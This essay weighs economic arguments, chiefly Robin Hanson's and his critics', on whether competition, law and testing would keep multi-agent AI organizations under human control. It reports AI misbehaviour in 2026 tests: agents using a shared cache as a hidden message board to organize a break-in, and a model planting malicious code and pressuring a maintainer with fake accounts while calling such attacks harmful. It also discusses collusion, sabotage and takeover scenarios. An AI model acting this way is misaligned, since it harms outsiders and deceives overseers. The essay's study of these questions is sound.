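Hanson, Shulman and Patel differ mainly over whether an organization's output per worker would keep rising as it grows. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, argue that the economy will be transformed when AI passes a threshold in coordination, and that skill at individual tasks isn't enough. Their paper *Organizing Intelligence* contains a simple example. For a firm with m workers,

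output per worker = L · e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) · (1 + m)^(c − 1)

L is the firm's competence at its tasks, and c measures how well its workers coordinate. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the net effect of working with more colleagues, and it drags output down whenever c is below 1. Output per worker then peaks at a size of

m* = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

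The best size is 6 workers if c is 0.75, 174 if c is 0.99 and 1,749 if c is 0.999. Greater competence makes every worker more productive but doesn't change the best size. If c is above 1, there is no best size, because a bigger firm always produces more per worker. One AI firm then supplies everything in a large enough market, though human firms can survive in small markets.

Below the threshold, the model supports Hanson's view that the drawbacks of size eventually outweigh its benefits. Above it, Patel's firm looks more plausible. Imas and colleagues argue that people stay below the threshold because they have limited attention, lose information when they hand work over, and have their own careers to protect. Copies of one AI model can pass on their entire working state and pursue a common objective, so they might exceed the threshold of 1. The paper presents these cases as scenarios, not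 forecasts, and leaves whether AI will cross the threshold to be tested by experiment.

It describes current agents as fairly poor at coordinating. In 2025 results it cites, teams of language-model agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks in benchmark workflows, and adding agents cut performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks whose steps must be done in order. Those agents are out of date, but Noam Brown of OpenAI said in September 2026 that coordination among agents accounted for less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs.

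The lack of giant AI firms so far is weak evidence that there won't be any. In a post about the essay, Imas says he expects AI to affect wages before it changes employment or the structure of markets. In the paper's example, adding AI that only matches the average person working alone lowers specialists' pay from 4.15 to 2.90, though everyone keeps their job.

### A thousand agents and one theorem

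*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. In it, 1,000 agents divided the work of writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A lead agent split up the problem and assigned the parts to 999 helpers. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work, and an automatic grader checked their submissions. The lead was also a language model, so in this case software did the broad supervisory work that Hanson had expected to suit brains.

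The team finished in 28.7 hours. In an earlier project, a researcher and dozens of agents took 11 days, and their proof was seven times as long. The better organization doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the new team ran a newer model and started with 47 proved lemmas from the earlier work. People had also supplied 59 intermediate milestones. One successful run also can't show that output per agent rises with team size. Testing that would require teams of different sizes working on the same problem.

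Anthropic's first attempts at the earlier project had failed because the agents lost track of what had been done and stopped working together effectively. The company fixed this with a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and which pieces were ready to work on. The agents also needed more hardware, because when about 100 of them shared one machine, it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power so often that more than half the runs had to stop or restart.

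Proofs also suit this kind of team unusually well, because they split into parts and a computer can check each one. A company choosing its next product has no such check. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, with clear requests and results. They have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with different goals and no clear hierarchy. Anthropic's experiments found collusion and sabotage as well as failures to coordinate.

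Agents can also coordinate on the wrong thing. Imas and colleagues describe a July 2026 test of hacking skills in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared software cache and used it as a message board. They posted 70,000 messages, came to share false beliefs about how the test was grading them, and organized a break-in by 700 agents into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents coordinated impressively, but this did nothing for the people running the test. Even if copies escape the conflicts that limit human firms, as Shulman and Patel expect, their owner may still be unable to control them.

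### One model, one owner

A thousand agents under a lead divide their work much as a firm does, but a firm's employees own their skills. They can bargain, or quit and join a rival, which is one way innovations spread. Agents can't leave, and one owner can hold the model and everything the team learns. Employees' pay can also depend on whom they work with. In the example from *Organizing Intelligence*, coders earn 1.49 each when they work only with other coders and 4.13 when they team up with writers, though they are no better at coding. An AI copy costs 1 in either case, the price of its computing power.

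A team that runs a single model is also much less diverse than a human firm. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the collective intelligence of human organizations mainly to parallel work and to the diversity that comes from specialization. Copies of one model provide plenty of parallel work but not the benefits of specialization. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8 under the formula Imas and colleagues use, which penalizes weak spots. A writer with the opposite scores also has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 at both tasks would beat either person but lose to the team, and a thousand copies of it would still have a competence of 3.

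Lack of diversity also makes mistakes harder to catch. Three reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will all miss the same error one time in a thousand if their misses are independent, but one time in ten if they have identical blind spots. Lean made up for this in the Fermat experiment because it doesn't share Claude's blind spots. Owners can get some diversity back by training copies differently or by using models from several companies. But those models don't share weights and may not share aims, so some of the coordination problems that copying had removed come back.

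## Would competition and law keep AI organizations under control?

Hanson doesn't expect owners to control AI organizations fully. People don't fully control their firms or governments either, and he thinks they manage well enough. In *AI Risk, Again* he extends that experience to AI. The argument has five steps:

1. Organizations are hard to control. Their leaders take what economists call rents, which are benefits they get from their position at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. Sometimes leaders seize control outright in a coup.
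2. Competition between organizations keeps the rents tolerable, even though large organizations far outperform any individual.
3. AI ventures may be harder to control, because humans will be slower and less competent than the AIs, and culturally more distant from them. But rents two or four times as high would still be tolerable.
4. Each venture will be only a small part of the world, as firms are today.
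5. So people as a whole would do fine, even if a coup happened inside some venture from time to time.

Hanson gives no figure for today's rents. If they are 5% of what organizations produce, quadrupling them would leave people with 80% instead of 95%. An economy that doubles every three months would make up that difference in about three weeks. But if rents are already 25%, quadrupling them would leave people with nothing.

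The argument also depends on ventures failing independently. Suppose there are 1,000 ventures of equal size, each with a 1% chance of a coup in any year. About ten fail in a typical year, and their owners lose about 1% of the world's assets. If all 1,000 run copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, they could all fail at once. The average yearly loss would be the same, but there would be a 1% chance each year of losing everything, or about a 40% chance over fifty years.

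Hanson argues in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) that competition would help keep AI organizations under control. Other armies limit what any one army can do, and tenants can leave a bad landlord. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the taxi firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran the whole firm could do more damage before investors cut off its money, but they would bear most of it. Where a loss of control could hurt bystanders, as with cars or planes, Hanson would rely on liability insurance.

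In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for Quillette, Hanson argues that law would also help control AIs. Firms are liable for the harm their AIs do, and testing is cheap, so he expects them to test their AIs closely, including in unusual situations and for deception. He doesn't think legal control requires AIs to be good, because in his view people mostly obey the law out of fear of punishment and disapproval, and the same threats could work on AIs.

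Hanson also thinks it is too early to work out the details of controlling AI. Nobody in 1500 could have designed controls for a twentieth-century corporation. In "An Outside View of AI Control", reprinted in *Our Future*, he says that people mostly improve their controls after seeing how real systems behave, and that it can be worth paying a lot to change an entrenched design. He said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that money spent on the problem now can't be spent later, when people will understand it better. However, waiting to learn from failures works only if people survive them.

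### Who would notice in time?

Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur who later debated Hanson in 2024, replied to the post in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He first objects to how Hanson uses history. Hanson extrapolates from past changes in economic growth to a transition that lasts about a decade, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems. Shapira asks how anyone can know when such a trend applies. He argues that to find out whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would kill everybody on Earth, one would study the effects of the explosion, not the usual length of economic transitions.

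Hanson replied in the comments that Shapira offers no other basis for estimating the speed of change and only appeals to uncertainty. That's fair, but Hanson is working from just three earlier transitions, which are very little evidence about how long the next one will take.

Shapira grants that big organizations are somewhat superintelligent, but he expects AI to be so much smarter that experience with organizations tells us little. He accepts that people today know as little about future AI as people in 1500 knew about modern firms, but points out that the people of 1500 weren't a decade or two away from building something smarter than a team of 100 von Neumanns, which would probably kill them if they couldn't control it. He also thinks Hanson's picture of many ventures with occasional coups leaves out the dangerous part, because it describes a world where humanity has already survived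 the arrival of superhuman AI.

Shapira also rejects the obstacles Hanson sees to a local explosion. He thinks a superintelligence could build its own economy from scratch, whatever its rivals did, and that coordination would be a minor problem given its abilities. Hanson says the system would also have to be an agent with its own goals, but Shapira thinks a small modification would turn any superintelligent tool into one. Hanson also points out that people have wrongly predicted mass automation about every three decades since the 1930s. Shapira replies that the machines behind those predictions were all below the critical threshold, which he places somewhere near human intelligence.

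Hanson's best reply is that most of this assumes a dominant AI already exists. An AI becomes dominant only after it has outgrown all the others, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth.

One commenter suggested that the owners might fail for ordinary reasons. In 2023 AI developers had no good measure of which abilities were dangerous, and no automatic way to halt training when a model reached them. A developer that stopped would have to worry about competitors, and about impatient employees who might take the discovery elsewhere. Hanson answered that businesses track their revenue closely and would investigate if customers began to leave. The commenter replied that commercial software is full of bugs anyway, and that an AI planning a takeover would have no reason to hurt revenue first.

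The commenter is right about revenue. An owner can use it to spot an AI that does its job badly, but not one that does its job well while hiding its goals. Developers have since become better at measuring models' abilities. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra show that an owner can notice a dangerous skill and respond, but it is harder to find out what a model will do with that skill.

### Are smarter agents worse agents?

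Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a slower kind of failure in 2019. He expects AI to be best at goals that are easy to measure. An AI can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob decide whether he should. As AI takes over more work, companies might raise their profits by manipulating customers, and police forces might reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security. Systems that seek influence would tend to spread because they would game whatever standard people used to judge them, and eventually many of them might stop obeying at once.

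Hanson treated this as a principal–agent problem in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He expects losses to agents to grow roughly in proportion to the work they do, so people who get twice as much from AI would lose about twice as much to it. Christiano's scenario requires the losses to grow so much faster than the gains that people end up worse off. Hanson knows of nothing in the economic literature to support that. Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when they can hide what they know and do, or when they can easily coordinate with each other, but not simply because they are smarter. Economists' models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and the rents agents collect are still modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers and isn't obviously better off with stupid ones.

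But the standard models usually assume that the employer reasons perfectly too. As one commenter pointed out, a perfectly rational employer never hires an agent who would leave it worse off, so these models can't produce the outcome that Christiano fears. Christiano replied that the young monarch suffers when the king next door gets smarter advisers, because keeping up means handing over more and more decisions without being able to judge them. Hanson said that some models do include employers with limited rationality, and that rents don't increase hugely in those models. He asked for a concrete model in which smarter agents leave both competitors worse off. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson tested Hanson's argument and concluded that economists had studied situations too different from the AI scenarios for their findings to transfer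 easily.

Hanson's evidence is also about agents in general, but a commenter on Stuart Armstrong's reply to Hanson, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, said the real issue is whether at least one powerful AI turns dangerous. In the example of 1,000 ventures, some are almost certain to fail every year, so Hanson's reassurance holds only if none of them is powerful enough to threaten everyone else.

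### What if AIs act together?

Many small ventures could be as dangerous as a single large one if they cooperated. Yudkowsky has argued that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. Hanson finds it quite implausible that they would all merge into one system.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued with Hanson about this in *Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, a forum thread on the 2022 post. Kokotajlo thinks human-level coordination would be enough for AIs to escape human control. European powers divided up much of the world even though they fought each other constantly. A Native American who expected European laws and alliances to protect his people too would have been disastrously wrong.

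Hanson replied that AIs would start from a different position because people build them and put each one to work for a particular owner. He could believe that AIs would become powerful, but he doubted that they would naturally unite against people. When Kokotajlo brought up horses, which also lost out to a more capable species, Hanson noted that horses didn't build humans or put them to work.

Kokotajlo answered with a story about Atlantis, an island that hires and buys large numbers of Europeans from 1500 on but forbids its own people to understand European ideas. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the natives 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in charge, even though the Europeans came to serve them and arrived on their terms.

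The story assumes that the Europeans have their own aims. AIs that really wanted what their various owners wanted would be on different sides, as Hanson expects. Kokotajlo agrees that building the AIs gives people a huge advantage if they either get the AIs' aims right or limit the AIs' abilities. So the disagreement about coalitions is partly about whether testing works. The agents that organized a break-in through a shared cache in July 2026 showed that AIs can join forces without being told to. But they were all taking the same test, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents that work for rival owners.

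In the Quillette essay Hanson gives another reason for AIs to hold back. Anyone who joins a violent seizure of property has to fear becoming the target of the next one. This would restrain AIs less if they saw humans as an obviously separate group. They could then rob humans while respecting each other's property, much as the European powers treated their colonies and each other.

### When firms no longer need people

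*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labor. Workers can strike or refuse to work for a harmful industry, and customers can boycott it. Governments that depend on taxes from their citizens' work have reason to listen to those citizens.

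AI could weaken all of these checks at once. A harmful company could staff itself with AIs, and a strike would achieve little if AIs could do the strikers' jobs. People without wages would have less to spend, so their boycotts would cost firms less. They could still vote, but a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep representing them. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete.

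Suppose labor's share of income fell from 60% to 10% while the economy grew sixfold. Workers as a group would earn as much as they do now, but because their share was smaller, firms would have much less reason to care what workers wanted. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They call it absolute disempowerment when AI firms outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

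This scenario is harder for Hanson to answer than a coup, because the competition he relies on would help cause it. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to a faster rival that lets AI decide. Competition makes firms serve whoever has money to spend, and those customers could increasingly be other AI-run firms. Such firms could still sue each other and keep each other honest, since neither requires human workers or customers.

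Hanson's answer is mostly about ownership. He divides the world into the AIs, the people who own AIs or the things AIs need, and everyone else, which today means almost everyone. In a sudden transition, he says, the third group would lose most of its wealth and its ability to earn a living, and most humans might starve if there were not enough charity. He proposes insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if AI suddenly takes most jobs. He thinks this would be more reliable than local taxes on AI, because the new wealth might be concentrated in a few places. But someone would have to enforce the insurance contracts at the time when governments least needed the people who held them.

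He also concedes that in the slower case, AIs might acquire more of the world's wealth by being more patient or productive than people, and that they could collect rents from owners who can't follow what the AIs are doing. People might live comfortably but no longer be central to running civilization. Kulveit and colleagues consider that an enormous loss even if living standards hold up. Hanson doesn't think it is necessarily unacceptable if the AIs earned their position under the rules people use now.

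In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson argues that human values were going to be displaced anyway. Cultures have changed at roughly the same rate as economies, and he expects economic change to become more than fifty times as fast in the next century or so. People's descendants would soon have very different values even if they were all human. He hopes that older minds could retire and live on their investments, but he calls such hopes "far from assured" if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. This is a large concession, because he relies on property law to protect people.

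*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) accepts that power could end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials, but questions whether they would lose it too. If their AIs do what they want, it is hard to see why the few dozen people who control the leading companies and governments would compete so fiercely that they lost power. This is a good reason to doubt that every human would be disempowered, but it gives no reason to think that people outside this small group would keep their power.

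### A model that misbehaved in a test

In 2022 Hanson wrote that no recent machine-learning system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. A year later he said that chatbots were especially unlike the broadly capable agents with hidden intentions that people feared. Models now work as agents, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests them, has published a detailed account of one behaving badly.

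According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on July 28, during a routine test of AI agents' hacking ability. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some of their safety filters. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that AISI then reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the scope of the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

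Much of this fits Hanson's expectations. The testers used unusual conditions, people noticed the problem, and the damage stayed local. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that AISI changed its testing procedures afterward, which is the kind of learning from real systems that Hanson recommends. Because the test conditions were permissive, the case is also weaker evidence about how the same models behave in ordinary products.

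But a government institute found the problem, whereas Hanson relies mainly on the firms that make AIs and the customers who use them. The model had also acted against outsiders before anyone stopped it, and the data traffic revealed what it was doing.

AISI replayed the scenario to find out why the model had attacked, and published a follow-up in October. Mythos 5 didn't attack less often when told that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so a tester who had only asked for its opinion would have been badly misled. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave if they thought the situation was real.
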